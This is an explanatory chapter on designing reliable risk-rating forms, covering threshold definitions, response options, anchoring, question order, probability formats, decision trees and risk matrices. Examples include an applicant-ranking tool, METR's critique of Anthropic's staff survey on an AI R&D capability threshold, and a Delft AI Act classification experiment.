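Designers often add an "other" option to catch whatever they forgot, but the fault tree results show that people put too little in it, so the main harms still need lines of their own. Leaving the option out also causes problems. CVSS has no separate answer for a weakness that does no damage by itself, so one of Wunder and colleagues' participants arbitrarily chose "Physical" as the attack vector to force a low score. An "other" box with room for an explanation would have let the participant record the real objection.

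### Two definitions of "high" for the applicant-ranking tool

Suppose the warehouse operator has its own risk form, separate from the AI Act, under which the tool is high-risk because of what it does. A vague definition might be:

"High: the tool is likely to cause significant harm to applicants."

A precise one might be:

The risk is "High" if, over the last ten vacancies, either women or men reached the first two pages of the list less than 80% as often as the other group.

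The 80% threshold comes from a rule of thumb that US regulators have used for hiring since 1978. With 400 applicants per vacancy and 20 to a page, the first two pages hold 400 of the 4,000 applicants over ten vacancies. Suppose 2,400 men and 1,600 women applied, and 280 men and 120 women reached those pages. The rates are 11.7% for men and 7.5% for women, so women reached them 64% as often as men. This is below 80%, so the tool is high-risk. The vendor's lawyer and the personnel manager will get the same answer from the same records unless one of them makes a mistake, which the other can find. With the vague definition, the lawyer could reopen the argument by replying that recruiters are free to open any application.

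Even with the precise definition, a small change in the results can change the rating. With 260 men and 140 women on the first two pages, the ratio is 81% and the tool is not high-risk. If two of those women were replaced with men, the ratio would fall to 79% and the tool would be high-risk. The raters will agree on both results, but the tool is hardly more dangerous in the second case. The definition can also raise a false alarm, for example if the job requires a forklift licence and more of the men have one.

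The harms it misses are more worrying. It doesn't cover age or disability, and the operator may not record disability. If the tool can't read CVs laid out in two columns, it may rank good applicants of both sexes on page 15 without changing the ratio. A leak of all 4,000 CVs wouldn't count either. A new tool also has no last ten vacancies to check.

Adding a rule for age would be easy, but no list of ratios will cover every risk. A better form would keep the ratio as one sufficient reason for "high" and add a second: "or the rater can describe another way in which the tool could keep applicants from getting an interview or expose their data". Raters will agree less about the second reason, so the form should record which one they used. Psychiatrists faced a similar trade-off between agreement and coverage when they wrote explicit criteria for their diagnoses.

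The vendor will also read the definition. If the vendor shows 40 applicants per page instead of 20, the first two pages will hold twice as many people, and the ratio will usually move closer to 100% even though the ranking has not changed. The definition should therefore refer to the top 40 applicants, not to pages.

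## Response options, labels and other cues on the form

Even a rater with a settled opinion has to choose from the answers on the form. The form's title, headings, visible numbers and earlier questions can also influence that choice. A short questionnaire that helped Anthropic classify one of its own models in February 2026 is a useful example because an outside organisation saw the questions and published a detailed critique.

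### Sixteen colleagues and one threshold

The model was Claude Opus 4.6, which newer models have since overtaken. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for matching safeguards to a model's abilities, contained a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher" at the company. Such a model would need strong protection against theft, which Opus 4.6 already had. Anthropic would also have to explain in writing how it had addressed the risk of the model pursuing its own goals.

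Anthropic had previously relied on automated tests to rule out that a model had reached the threshold, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do a researcher's job. Opus 4.6 passed most of them. On one set of research tasks it scored 0.61, and only a score below 0.60 would have ruled this out. The decision therefore rested mainly on a survey of 16 technical staff, according to the model's system card, a public report on its testing.

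In the survey's main question, Anthropic asked whether three months of improvements to the model's tools and scaffolding (the software that lets a model work through a task in steps) could turn it into a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher, known internally as an L4. Eleven people chose the lowest available answer, "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Three thought a replacement was likely with such improvements, and two thought it was already possible.

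Anthropic then contacted the five who had not chosen the lowest answer. Several had given other answers that seemed to clash with this one, such as that the model probably couldn't handle week-long tasks even with human help. According to Anthropic, all five either had been thinking of an easier or different threshold or were more pessimistic on reflection. The system card gives the result as 0 of 16.

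Sixteen people rated the same model, which provides a small test of inter-rater agreement. Their initial agreement was low. Only 65 of the 120 possible pairs of raters (54%) were on the same side of the line, barely above the 50% expected from coin tosses. After the conversations, everyone who had answered agreed, but Krippendorff warns about agreement that comes from discussion.

Some of the early disagreement may have been legitimate. Each person judged the work of an L4 in their own field, and the model could have been closer to replacing a junior researcher in one team than in another. Some people had also used versions of the model earlier than the final one.

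### METR's objections

The critique is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, was reviewing Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026), which used the survey as part of its case that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was "very low". Anthropic gave METR the survey questions and summaries of the five follow-ups, and kept a right to veto publication but removed nothing.

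METR's most serious objection to the form was that the lowest answer covered too wide a range. Someone who thought the chance was 1% had to tick the same box as someone who thought it was 49%. Sixteen sincere ticks in that box would therefore be compatible with any risk from 0% to 50%, so a company couldn't use the form to show that something is very unlikely.

METR also suspected that some of the survey's wording made staff somewhat more likely to understate what the model could do, though it classed this as a minor issue. The survey was titled "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", where ASL-4 is the level of safeguards at stake, and staff read at the start that it was "one of our main inputs on ruling out or in ASL-4". METR was especially concerned about the label on the table containing the main question, which mentioned capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". It did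 not think it wrong to mention the survey's purpose.

The follow-ups were another minor issue for METR. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than on a form, although METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. Even neutral follow-ups could skew the results, because Anthropic contacted only people who gave high answers. If four of the 16 had misread the question, two wrongly answering "likely" and two wrongly answering "unlikely", the follow-ups would correct only the "likely" answers. Anthropic had a good reason to check answers that looked inconsistent, but it should have checked the low ones in the same way, for instance by looking for anyone who ticked "unlikely" while reporting an enormous gain in productivity.

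One of the five never directly answered the question, even after the follow-up. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different". The Risk Report still stated that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR wrote in the summary of its original review that this counted a missing response as a negative one. According to METR, it would be more accurate to say that 15 people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the statement.

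The survey described the scaffolding improvements as "modest", but the Risk Report left that word out, which made the result look slightly stronger than it was. According to the system card, some respondents thought Opus 4.6 would already reach the threshold with sufficiently powerful scaffolding. Their view is compatible with a unanimous "unlikely" only if the question is about limited improvements.

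METR also doubted that people can judge how much AI affects their own work, and a randomised trial it published in July 2025 supports that doubt. In the trial, 16 experienced software developers estimated afterwards that AI tools had made them about 20% faster, when the tools had made them 19% slower. The tools dated from early 2025, so the slowdown would be poor evidence about current ones, but the error in self-assessment is still relevant. The developers overrated the help they got, whereas METR feared that the wording of Anthropic's form would lead staff to underrate the model. The 16 answers to Anthropic's form don't show which error was larger.

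Staff estimates of their own productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%, with a median of 100%. This spread could come from different jobs or different meanings of "productivity". In its own larger survey, METR (2026) separates speed from value, which it defines as what a respondent's team or leadership would find valuable. An engineer who uses AI to make twenty extra charts that nobody needed has gained a lot of speed but produced little extra value.

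### Why METR accepted the conclusion

METR agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but not because of the survey. It relied on its own tests of the model and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that Opus 4.6 had automated a dangerous field of research. It would probably have disagreed based on the Risk Report alone. Much of the additional evidence did not exist when Anthropic made its decision, so the conclusion may well have been right even if the form was unreliable.

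METR also thought the form's question was too narrow. If AI did all the engineering, ran the experiments and analysed the results while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously without AI fully replacing anyone. Better response options would not reveal this speedup, since every rater could truthfully answer "unlikely".

METR recommended adding an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)", or letting people enter any percentage. It wanted more respondents, a description of how long each had used the model, and neutral wording instead of a survey framed around ruling something out. It also suggested tracking other signs, such as the efficiency of algorithms and spending on AI research.

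Even with a perfect form, the small number of respondents limits how much the result can show. If the 16 were a random sample of technical staff and all of them sincerely answered "unlikely", up to about 21% of their colleagues could still disagree (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval). The actual sample was not random, because Anthropic deliberately included people from infrastructure and maintenance as well as heavy users of the model, after earlier surveys had concentrated on heavy users. It acknowledged that heavy users may have unusually automatable work, while people who rarely use a model know little about it.

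Anthropic acknowledged that its evidence was weak, calling the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It had not set a deciding number of "yes" answers in advance, though it expected a model at the threshold to get many of them across most or all teams. It also wrote a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which it would have had to do if the model had crossed the threshold, so a wrong classification would have changed little in practice. The survey had more influence on the Risk Report, which gave the model's limited abilities as the reason for rating the risk very low.

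### Later surveys and thresholds

Anthropic surveyed 18 people about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. One thought the company already had a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four thought there was a 50% chance it would have one after three months of work on scaffolding. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had before, but it didn't hold one this time.

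That makes the first answers comparable. Five of 16 people (31%) gave an answer above the lowest option for Opus 4.6, and five of 18 (28%) gave a comparable answer for Mythos Preview. Yet Anthropic describes Mythos Preview's gains as above its previous trend, and on one programming task, with the same standard scaffold, the newer model made code run 399 times faster, against 190 times for Opus 4.6. The samples are so small that chance could hide a real increase, with 95% intervals of 11% to 59% for Opus 4.6 and 10% to 53% for Mythos Preview. Different people may also have taken part, or staff may have raised their idea of what a junior researcher does as the models improved. Whatever the reason, a form that gives much the same result for two such different models is a poor way to detect when one of them crosses a risk threshold.

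Anthropic considered the results "consistent with" Mythos Preview not being a replacement. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Mythos the System Card*, objected that this was the wrong test. A commenter who thought his objection had an extra "not" restated it as saying that the results would need to be inconsistent with the model being a replacement, and they are not. The objection is right, because five doubtful answers out of 18 could come from a model that falls short or from one that is already a replacement on a few teams.

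By then the survey was no longer Anthropic's main evidence. The company's Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, relied on conversations with staff and on watching how research was done, and the system card gives examples of the model's mistakes. Anthropic concedes that the basis for this judgement is hard to show others. An officer's overall impression gives reviewers much less to examine than even a flawed form, where METR could read the table label and object to it.

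The threshold had also changed, while the survey still asked about an L4.

| When | What would cross the threshold |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Fully automating the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher |
| Mythos Preview | Replacing all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or dramatically speeding up AI progress (for example, doubling its pace) through automated research |
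| Risk Report, August 2026 | "a doubling over pre-AI-assisted rates of progress" |

A well-founded "yes" on whether the model could replace an L4 would have meant that it had crossed the threshold under the rule for Opus 4.6. The same answer would not mean that under the rule for Mythos Preview, because replacing junior staff is less than replacing everyone.

The August wording, quoted in the LessWrong post *AI hallucinating misleading information*, specifies that "doubling" is measured from the "pre-AI-assisted" pace of research. Without that starting point, two raters could disagree about whether the pace had doubled. If it was 100 before AI assistance, 150 last year and 210 now, it has more than doubled since before AI but risen by only 40% in a year. However, raters now have to estimate how fast the field would be moving without AI, which nobody can observe, whereas a researcher knows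 what a junior colleague's work involves.

Anthropic has since reported finer measurements. It found Mythos 5 "well below the capability level of our human engineers". Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, gives scores from the August report on a test of how well models could substitute for the company's researchers: 54.8% for Mythos Preview, 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 62.8% for an unreleased system called Model 2. Differences of this size would not show on a form with a single box for everything below 50% likelihood. Someone still has to decide which score counts as substitution. According to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger “Model 2”* (2026), the company also reported signs that its models were getting faster at automated research.

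### Numbers in view

METR's point about the lowest box follows from what the box covers, so it doesn't need an experiment to support it. Its points about the title, the label and the follow-ups are suspicions, because all 16 people saw the same form and there is no second group to compare them with. Anthropic could have given half of them a neutral version, but with only eight people in each group, even four high answers in one and one in the other would not have been a statistically significant difference. Experiments elsewhere have shown that broadly similar cues can change answers, but not that they did so at Anthropic.

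Anchoring is the best established of these effects. In an experiment that Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1974, people watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. They then said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that unrelated number, and gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 for those who had seen 10 and 45 for those who had seen 65. Many Labs, a project that repeated well-known psychology experiments with more than 6,000 people in 2014, found strong anchoring on all four questions it tested.

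Professionals with plenty of information are susceptible too. Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale (1987) had estate agents inspect a real house and read a thick file about it. The files differed only in the asking price and figures derived from it. Agents who saw an asking price of $65,900 valued the house at $67,811 on average, and those who saw $83,900 valued it at $75,190. The difference between the average valuations was 41% of the difference between the asking prices. An asking price, unlike the number on a spun wheel, carries some information, so a small adjustment might have been reasonable, but few agents reported relying on it.

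AI risk forms often contain such numbers, for instance last year's score or the vendor's own assessment. If raters were influenced as strongly as the estate agents were, their average rating would be about 1.6 points higher when a vendor declared a risk of 7 out of 10 than when it declared a 3. This estimate is extrapolated from house valuations. Hiding the vendor's figure until the rater has recorded an independent one is an easy way to guard against the effect.

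METR wrote that the table label might "anchor" staff, but the label gave no estimate of the model's ability, so anchoring experiments that use numbers are only loosely relevant. Research on what people have in mind when they make a forecast is more relevant. Stephen Hoch found in 1985 that business students made less optimistic predictions about their job search if they first listed reasons why they might not get offers. A table about capabilities that a model is not expected to have could similarly bring its failures to mind. The students had been too optimistic, so their predictions also became more accurate. A cue that lowers ratings is therefore not always harmful, but a company deciding whether its own model needs safeguards shouldn't rely on an accidental cue to correct its staff's ratings.

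Staff also learned from the label what their employer expected. This influence differs from that of a number on a wheel, and it could affect people who had considered the evidence carefully.

### What the range of options suggests

Norbert Schwarz and colleagues showed in 1985 that people draw information from the list of options. They asked 132 German adults how much television they watched per day. Half chose from six options that ran from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The other half had options from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". In the low-range group, 16% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 38% in the high-range group.

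Most people don't keep count of how much television they watch, so they have to estimate. According to Schwarz, they assume the researchers know what is normal and have put it near the middle of the list. Someone who feels like an average viewer then picks a middle option, whatever hours it stands for. Seeing the low range, which placed people near the top of the list, also led them to describe television later as a more important part of their leisure time.

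Recruiters who use the applicant-ranking tool would be in much the same position if a form asked how many qualified applicants per vacancy end up beyond the second page. They can't know, because they seldom look there. If one form offered 0, 1, 2, 3 and "4 or more", and another offered "up to 3", "4 to 10", "11 to 20", "21 to 40" and "more than 40", a recruiter who thinks the tool is about as good as any other would probably choose the middle option on each, which is 2 on the first form and "11 to 20" on the second. It would be more honest to offer a "don't know" option, or to have someone read a sample of 50 applications from the later pages.

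Range effects complicate METR's advice to add a "<1%" option. People who hold that view need the option, but it also makes such a low answer look normal to everyone else. If Anthropic replaced its single low option with "<1%", "1% to 5%", "5% to 20%" and "20% to 50%", some staff who had never thought about the exact probability might choose an answer near the middle of the new list, well under 50%. The company would get more detailed and perhaps more reassuring answers, even though nobody had learned anything more about the model. No one has tested this on Anthropic's form.

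METR's alternative, an open percentage, avoids suggesting a range. But people who write "50%" often mean that they have no idea, as Baruch Fischhoff and Wändi Bruine de Bruin described in 1999. This would be a particular problem on a form whose threshold is 50%, because those answers would fall exactly on the threshold. A separate "don't know" box would at least give these people another way to answer.

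The numbers printed beside otherwise identical boxes can change people's answers. In a study published in 1991, Schwarz and colleagues asked Germans how successful they had been in life, on an eleven-point scale from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". When the points ran from 0 to 10, 34% of people chose one of the six lowest. When they ran from −5 to +5, only 13% did. People seem to have taken 0 to mean an absence of success when it was the lowest point, and −5 to mean outright failure.

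The same could happen with "no risk" and "extreme risk", particularly if a system might also make people safer. A hospital triage tool, for example, could prevent more harm than it causes, and raters may be more likely to consider this on a scale from −5 to +5 than on one from 0 to 10. Two departments that number their scales differently should not pool their results just because both scales have eleven points.

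### How many points a scale needs

Carolyn Preston and Andrew Colman (2000) had 149 people rate the service in a shop or restaurant on scales with 2 to 11 points, and on one with 101. Scales with two, three or four points did worst on several measures of reliability and validity. When people repeated their ratings later, their answers were most consistent on scales with about seven to ten points and tended to be less consistent on longer ones.

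No single number of response options is best for every form. Melanie Revilla, Willem Saris and Jon Krosnick found in 2014 that five-point scales gave better data than seven- or eleven-point scales when people rated their agreement with a statement. Neither study was about AI or probabilities, but together they suggest that a form with two or three options wastes information that raters have, and that 101 options may require distinctions they can't make consistently.

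Coarse options can also make raters look more reliable than they are. If two employees put the chance of replacing a junior researcher at 2% and 40%, they give the same answer on Anthropic's form. Adding a boundary at 10% would reveal their existing disagreement. Percent agreement would fall even though the form had improved, and a designer who judged the form by that figure alone would restore the old version. A company with a single yes-or-no decision to make could collect the finer answers and apply its cutoff afterwards, which would also show how much estimates on the same side of the cutoff differed.

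More response options would not have helped the five respondents whom Anthropic contacted if they really had a different threshold in mind, because the problem would have been how they understood "drop-in replacement".

### The order of questions and answers

An earlier answer can change a later one because people try to be consistent. In 1980 Howard Schuman and Stanley Presser repeated an experiment from the 1940s. They asked Americans whether the United States should let reporters from communist countries come and report as they saw fit. 55% said yes when this question came first, compared with 75% when it followed a question about whether communist countries should admit American reporters, presumably because refusing would then have looked unfair.

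The fairness norm behind that result has no obvious counterpart on a risk form, but consistency does. Anthropic found that some people who rated Opus 4.6 as a likely replacement for an L4 also thought it couldn't manage a week-long task with help. Fewer might have given the high answer if everyone had considered week-long tasks just before the main question. That would be an improvement if an L4 has to manage such tasks, because the reminder would help people apply the definition. But a list of reminders that contains only weaknesses would repeat the problem with the table label. METR did not criticise the order of the questions, and there is no evidence that the order affected the result.

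Order may also explain why the three psychiatrists gave such similar scores for the severity and likelihood of harm. A rater who has just given a 4 for one may start from 4 when considering the other. Jafari and colleagues' correlation of 0.91 could result from this, from a general impression of each reply, or from a real connection between severity and likelihood.

The order of the options also matters. Jon Krosnick and Duane Alwin reported in 1987 that people who picked the most important qualities for a child from a printed list tended to favour those near the top. When an interviewer reads a list aloud, the last options often gain instead, because people remember them best. A form that always begins with "low" may therefore collect a few more "low" ratings from hurried raters than one that begins with "high". Reversing the list for half of the raters would reveal any difference. Shuffling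 ordered categories completely would be a bad idea, because a list such as "medium, extreme, low, high" would cause other mistakes.

### Percentages and odds

How a form expresses probabilities can matter far more than the order of its boxes. The Forecasting Research Institute used two formats to ask members of the public about the chance of human extinction by 2100.

| Cause of extinction | Median answer as a percentage | Median answer as odds |
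|---|---|---|
| Any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million |
| AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million |

The answers for any cause differ by a factor of 750,000, and those for AI by a factor of 600,000. The share of people who reported heavy television viewing only roughly doubled between the two ranges of options.

The people who answered in odds also saw examples of very unlikely events with their probabilities. These examples could have acted as anchors, so the format may not explain the whole effect. But the format could plausibly matter too, because most people fill in percentages as whole numbers, and the smallest whole number above zero is 1. Going from 1% to one in a million means writing 0.0001%, which looks strange, while in odds it only takes adding four zeros to "1 in 100".

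The survey doesn't show that the odds are more accurate, even though that format makes small numbers easy to give. Nobody knows the true probability of extinction, and people who add zeros freely may be as far off as people who stop at 1%. The gap does suggest that most respondents had no particular number in mind and produced one to suit the form. Specialists who work with small probabilities every day might give more consistent answers.

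People also misjudge small probabilities that others present to them. Kimihiko Yamagishi found in 1997 that students rated a disease that kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people as riskier than one that kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second is nearly twice as deadly. A vendor who reports that a tool wrongly rejects "3 in 100" applicants may thus get a milder rating than one who reports the same rate as "300 in 10,000", because the count is smaller. A form can prevent this by requiring every vendor to use the same denominator.

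A lowest option of "<1%" would probably be fine for Anthropic's question about junior researchers, since little depends on whether the chance is 1 in 200 or 1 in 2 million. That difference matters a great deal when the question is about the chance of a catastrophe. A company that accepted a risk of up to one in a million would have to stop if it used the public's answers in percentages, but could carry on if it used the public's answers in odds. If a form must collect such small probabilities, it can show each answer in both formats before the rater confirms it, so that someone who types 2% also sees "1 in 50" and can correct it.

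## Decision trees, risk matrices and scores

In the last step of a rating, a rule such as a decision tree, a matrix or a formula converts the rater's answers into a category. Identical answers always produce the same category. When answers differ, some rules change the category over a small difference, while others assign the same category to raters who disagree about almost everything.

### Twelve questions in a row

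In a decision tree, each answer either leads to another question or ends the assessment. Suppose a case takes 12 questions, and two raters agree on each of them 95% of the time. If their disagreements are independent across questions, they follow the same path only 54% of the time (0.95¹²).

Real disagreements are probably not independent, because they tend to cluster in awkward cases. If they all fell on the same 5% of cases, the raters would follow the same path 95% of the time. If no case had more than one disagreement, the figure would be 40%, so independence isn't the worst possibility. The 54% is also too low when most cases leave the tree early, since the raters would still be on the same path 86% of the time after three questions. Different paths can also lead to the same category. Two raters may disagree about whether a tool for assessing trainees belongs under education or employment,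 but both areas are on the AI Act's high-risk list.

Agreement can also average 95% across questions even if one of them is very difficult. Gil Gasiola's *Rebuilding the pyramid* (2025) redraws the adopted AI Act as a diagram of yes-or-no questions. The applicant-ranking tool would need about four of them: whether it is a prohibited practice, is covered by EU product-safety law, has a use on the Annex III list and poses a significant risk. If two raters agreed 99% of the time on each of the first three and 60% on the last, they would follow the same path in 58% of cases. That is hardly better than with 12 questions, so shortening a tree helps little if the hard question remains.

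The order of the questions also matters. Gil Gasiola points out that the exemption for systems without significant risk applies to the Annex III list but not to products that need an outside safety assessment, so his diagram covers products first. A tree that began with significant risk could lead every rater to agree, wrongly, that such a product is not high-risk.

The Australian rule, which uses the highest individual rating as the overall rating, is similarly sensitive to a single answer. Suppose an official assesses eight risks that should all be rated "low" but has a 5% chance of ticking "high" for each. The overall rating will be high 34% of the time, an error on the side of caution. Two such officials, working independently, will get different overall ratings 45% of the time.

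### The Delft experiment

In *Navigating the EU AI Act Maze using a Decision-Tree Approach*, Hanif, Constantino and colleagues (2024) at Delft University of Technology tested whether a decision tree makes AI risk ratings more consistent. Their tree has 20 questions, of which a rater answers at most 12. It follows the 2021 draft of the AI Act and assigns each system one of the draft's four risk levels.

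Sixteen people who work with AI took part, seven with a legal background and nine without. Each classified four AI systems using only extracts from the draft, then four different systems using the tree. The researchers rotated the systems so that eight people rated each one without the tree and eight with it. Four systems were "obvious" cases that the draft covers, such as a spam filter. The other four came from publications that describe them as complicated.

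| | Without the tree | With the tree |
|---|---|---|
| Krippendorff's alpha, obvious cases | 0.32 | 0.44 |
| Krippendorff's alpha, other cases | 0.23 | 0.09 |
| Correct answers, obvious cases | 65.6% | 71.9% |

The tree seems to have helped on the easier cases but reduced agreement on the harder ones, where raters need help most. The effects are small, with correct answers on the obvious cases rising from 21 to 23 out of 32. Even the highest alpha was well below 0.67, Krippendorff's minimum for drawing tentative conclusions.

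The disputed cases suggest how a decision tree can lead raters to different categories. The first question, "Does it potentially cause significant harm to fundamental rights and Union values?", leaves a lot to judgement, and one participant asked when harm becomes "significant". One disputed case was a social robot that records the behaviour of children with autism to assist their treatment. Some raters saw a threat to a vulnerable group and ended at unacceptable risk. Others saw no significant harm, so they went on to different questions and ended at limited risk, two categories lower.

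Raters also disagreed about a system that detects a lorry driver's fatigue and plays a sound to keep the driver going. Some rated it an unacceptable risk because they thought it manipulated the driver, while others rated it high risk because they thought it benefited the driver and the employer. The dispute over software that predicts reoffending was partly about whether former offenders are a vulnerable group, and the dispute over speech transcription was about whether the software interacts with people enough to need a transparency notice.

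One of the "obvious" cases, a system that recognises patients' emotions, split the raters almost evenly between limited and high risk. Hanif and colleagues counted "high" as correct, but this is doubtful because the draft Act generally required only that people be told about emotion recognition, unless another rule made the system high-risk. Their paper lists emotion recognition among the changes the adopted Act made to the high-risk list. If "limited" was the better answer, the accuracy figures are wrong in both columns.

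On obvious cases, the tree lowered the lawyers' alpha from 0.51 to 0.43 but raised the non-lawyers' from 0.27 to 0.45. Hanif and colleagues suggest that lawyers classify such cases intuitively and that the tree makes them disagree more. The mix of cases could also explain the difference, because the rotation balanced the systems across all 16 people but not within each profession. Lawyers rated the spam filter five times without the tree and twice with it, while non-lawyers rated it three times without the tree and six times with it. The non-lawyers therefore had more easy ratings with the tree than without it, and the lawyers had fewer. On the harder cases, the tree lowered alpha in both groups, from 0.20 to 0.12 for lawyers and from 0.16 to −0.03 for non-lawyers. Accuracy on the obvious cases rose by one correct answer in each group.

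The tree's effect on speed was clearer. All eight people who already knew the draft Act took longer with the tree, and seven of the eight who didn't know it took less time. Everyone used the tree second, so the newcomers may have sped up because of practice, but that can't explain why the others slowed down.

The experiment can't settle whether trees raise or lower agreement, because each alpha is based on only four systems and has no confidence interval. The order may have affected agreement as well as speed, since people may have learned from the first four systems. The tree also predates the exemption for narrow procedural tasks. All the participants said in interviews that the tree was helpful, even though they agreed less on the harder cases when they used it, so a form's popularity with raters is weak evidence that it is reliable.

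### Multiplying likelihood by consequence

A common kind of risk matrix has five levels of likelihood and five of consequence. The rater chooses one of each, and the form multiplies the two numbers. Suppose that 1 to 4 counts as low, 5 to 9 as medium, 10 to 16 as high and 20 to 25 as extreme. (No two numbers from 1 to 5 multiply to 17, 18 or 19.)

| First rater (likelihood, consequence) | Second rater | Scores | Bands |
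|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 4 | 3, 5 | 8 and 15 | Medium and high |
| 1, 4 | 2, 5 | 4 and 10 | Low and high |
| 2, 5 | 5, 2 | 10 and 10 | High and high |

In the first two rows, the raters are one step apart on each answer and land in different bands. In the last row, they are three steps apart on each answer and get identical results. This last case could easily happen with the applicant-ranking tool. One rater imagines a qualified applicant missing an interview, which is very likely but minor, and answers (5, 2). The other imagines the tool systematically pushing women down the list, which seems unlikely but serious, and answers (2, 5). The report will show that both rated the risk as high, although they are worried about different harms that need different safeguards.

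Small disagreements between raters often change the band. Two raters can differ by one step on one answer and agree on the other in 40 ways, and the band changes in half of them. If one rater is a step stricter on both answers, the band changes in 15 of the 16 possible combinations.

Raters can get different results from a risk matrix because they disagree substantially about the risk. In the UK's National Risk Register, each likelihood level is about five times as probable as the one below. If consequences also grew fivefold per level, a rater who chose one level higher than another on both scales would be estimating about 25 times the expected harm, and the two should get different results. Labelling the levels 1 to 5 hides the size of that gap. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) reports two randomised experiments with 2,699 people, in which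 labels such as 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625 helped participants understand a matrix with such scales. The participants were reading finished matrices, so the experiments don't show whether these labels would make raters agree more.

### Cox's criticisms and the replies

The risk analyst Tony Cox, the best-known critic of risk matrices, argues in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix often puts very different risks in the same category, and it can put the smaller of two risks in the higher category. Its categories are too coarse to show where safety spending would reduce risk most. Severity is a matter of interpretation when the consequences are uncertain, so two users may give the same risk opposite ratings.

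A risk matrix can rank the smaller of two risks higher. Suppose each likelihood level covers 20 percentage points and each consequence level covers €1 million. A 39% chance of losing €3.9 million gets likelihood 2 and consequence 4, which is medium. A 21% chance of losing €4.1 million gets likelihood 2 and consequence 5, which is high. But the expected loss is about €1.5 million in the first case and €0.9 million in the second.

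Cox calls matrices "worse than useless" for some sets of risks in which the likely harms are mild and the severe ones rare. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood and severity, both measured from 0 to 1, into low and high at 0.5. It rates a risk low if both are low and medium if only one is high. Suppose also that likelihood and severity always add up to 0.75. A harm with a likelihood of 0.55 and a severity of 0.20 is rated medium, and the product of the two is 0.11. A harm with 0.375 for both is rated low, but its product is 0.14. Every medium risk in this set has a smaller product than every low one, so tossing a coin would rank them better than the matrix does. AI harms may partly follow this pattern, with frequent small errors and rare disasters, but they rarely fit it exactly.

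Cox also worked out what a consistent matrix would look like, and the blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains the proof. Every risk in the top category must be larger than every risk in the bottom one. A small increase must not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top. The top and bottom categories must treat equal risks alike as far as the grid allows. With three levels on each side and three categories, only one design meets all these conditions. Its bottom row and left column are low, its top right cell is high and the other three cells are medium.

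Under that design, any risk in the lowest likelihood level is rated low, however severe, because the level extends down to a likelihood of zero, where even a catastrophe has an expected harm close to zero. A company worried about a very unlikely AI catastrophe would do better to assess such risks separately, outside the matrix.

Others want to abandon matrices completely. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) discusses 24 problems and proposes fully quantitative methods instead. One problem is doing arithmetic with levels that only show an order. A consequence rated 4 is worse than one rated 2, but not necessarily twice as bad.

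Matrices also have defenders. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* says that they quickly show which issues are most significant. Talbot's *What's right with risk matrices?* (2017) replies to Cox point by point. Talbot, who helped build a commercial risk platform that includes matrices, accepts the criticisms but argues that any tool can give different risks the same rating. In his view, a matrix only informs a decision, and it rarely matters whether a risk is third or fourth on the list. He thinks most of the flaws matter only when people use a matrix alone.

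The reply works for a workshop where managers discuss a list of risks and then use their judgement. It is much weaker for a form whose result triggers duties automatically, because there the matrix result determines the decision. Talbot's point about other tools is also only partly right. A numerical estimate can distinguish a 21% chance from a 39% chance, although the extra precision doesn't help if the rater is guessing.

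Talbot also claims that independent teams will usually reach "similar, if not identical, rankings" if the form defines its levels and the risks precisely. He recommends that each risk statement name the consequence, what is at risk, the source and the event. "Discrimination" would not qualify, but "Women lose interviews because the tool learned from past hiring decisions" comes closer and would stop raters from imagining different harms. The advice is sensible, but Talbot gives no data on agreement.

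In *Are We Objective?*, Kosovac, Davidson and Malano (2019) had 77 water industry professionals in Melbourne rate seven invented projects using their own employers' risk procedures. Scores for every project ranged from low to extreme. Even a routine job, replacing a pipe along a busy road, received scores from 1 to 20. About two-thirds of its ratings fell between 3 and 10, a range that still runs from low to high. The published averages and spreads give an estimated ICC of roughly 0.15 for a single rater, on the square-root scale used in the paper. That is about as low as the psychiatrists' figure for the severity of harm from chatbot replies.

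The study is weaker evidence against matrices than it looks. In the Safety of Work podcast episode *How subjective is technical risk assessment?*, two safety researchers note that the raters had only a couple of paragraphs about each project and had to give the whole project one score. Some of the disagreement therefore probably came from differences in information. This fits Talbot's view that raters can't agree on poorly defined risks. Nobody rated the projects without a matrix, so the study can't show whether the matrix improved or worsened agreement. The paper also lists a score of 10 as medium in one table and high in another.

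### Splitting a judgement into observable factors

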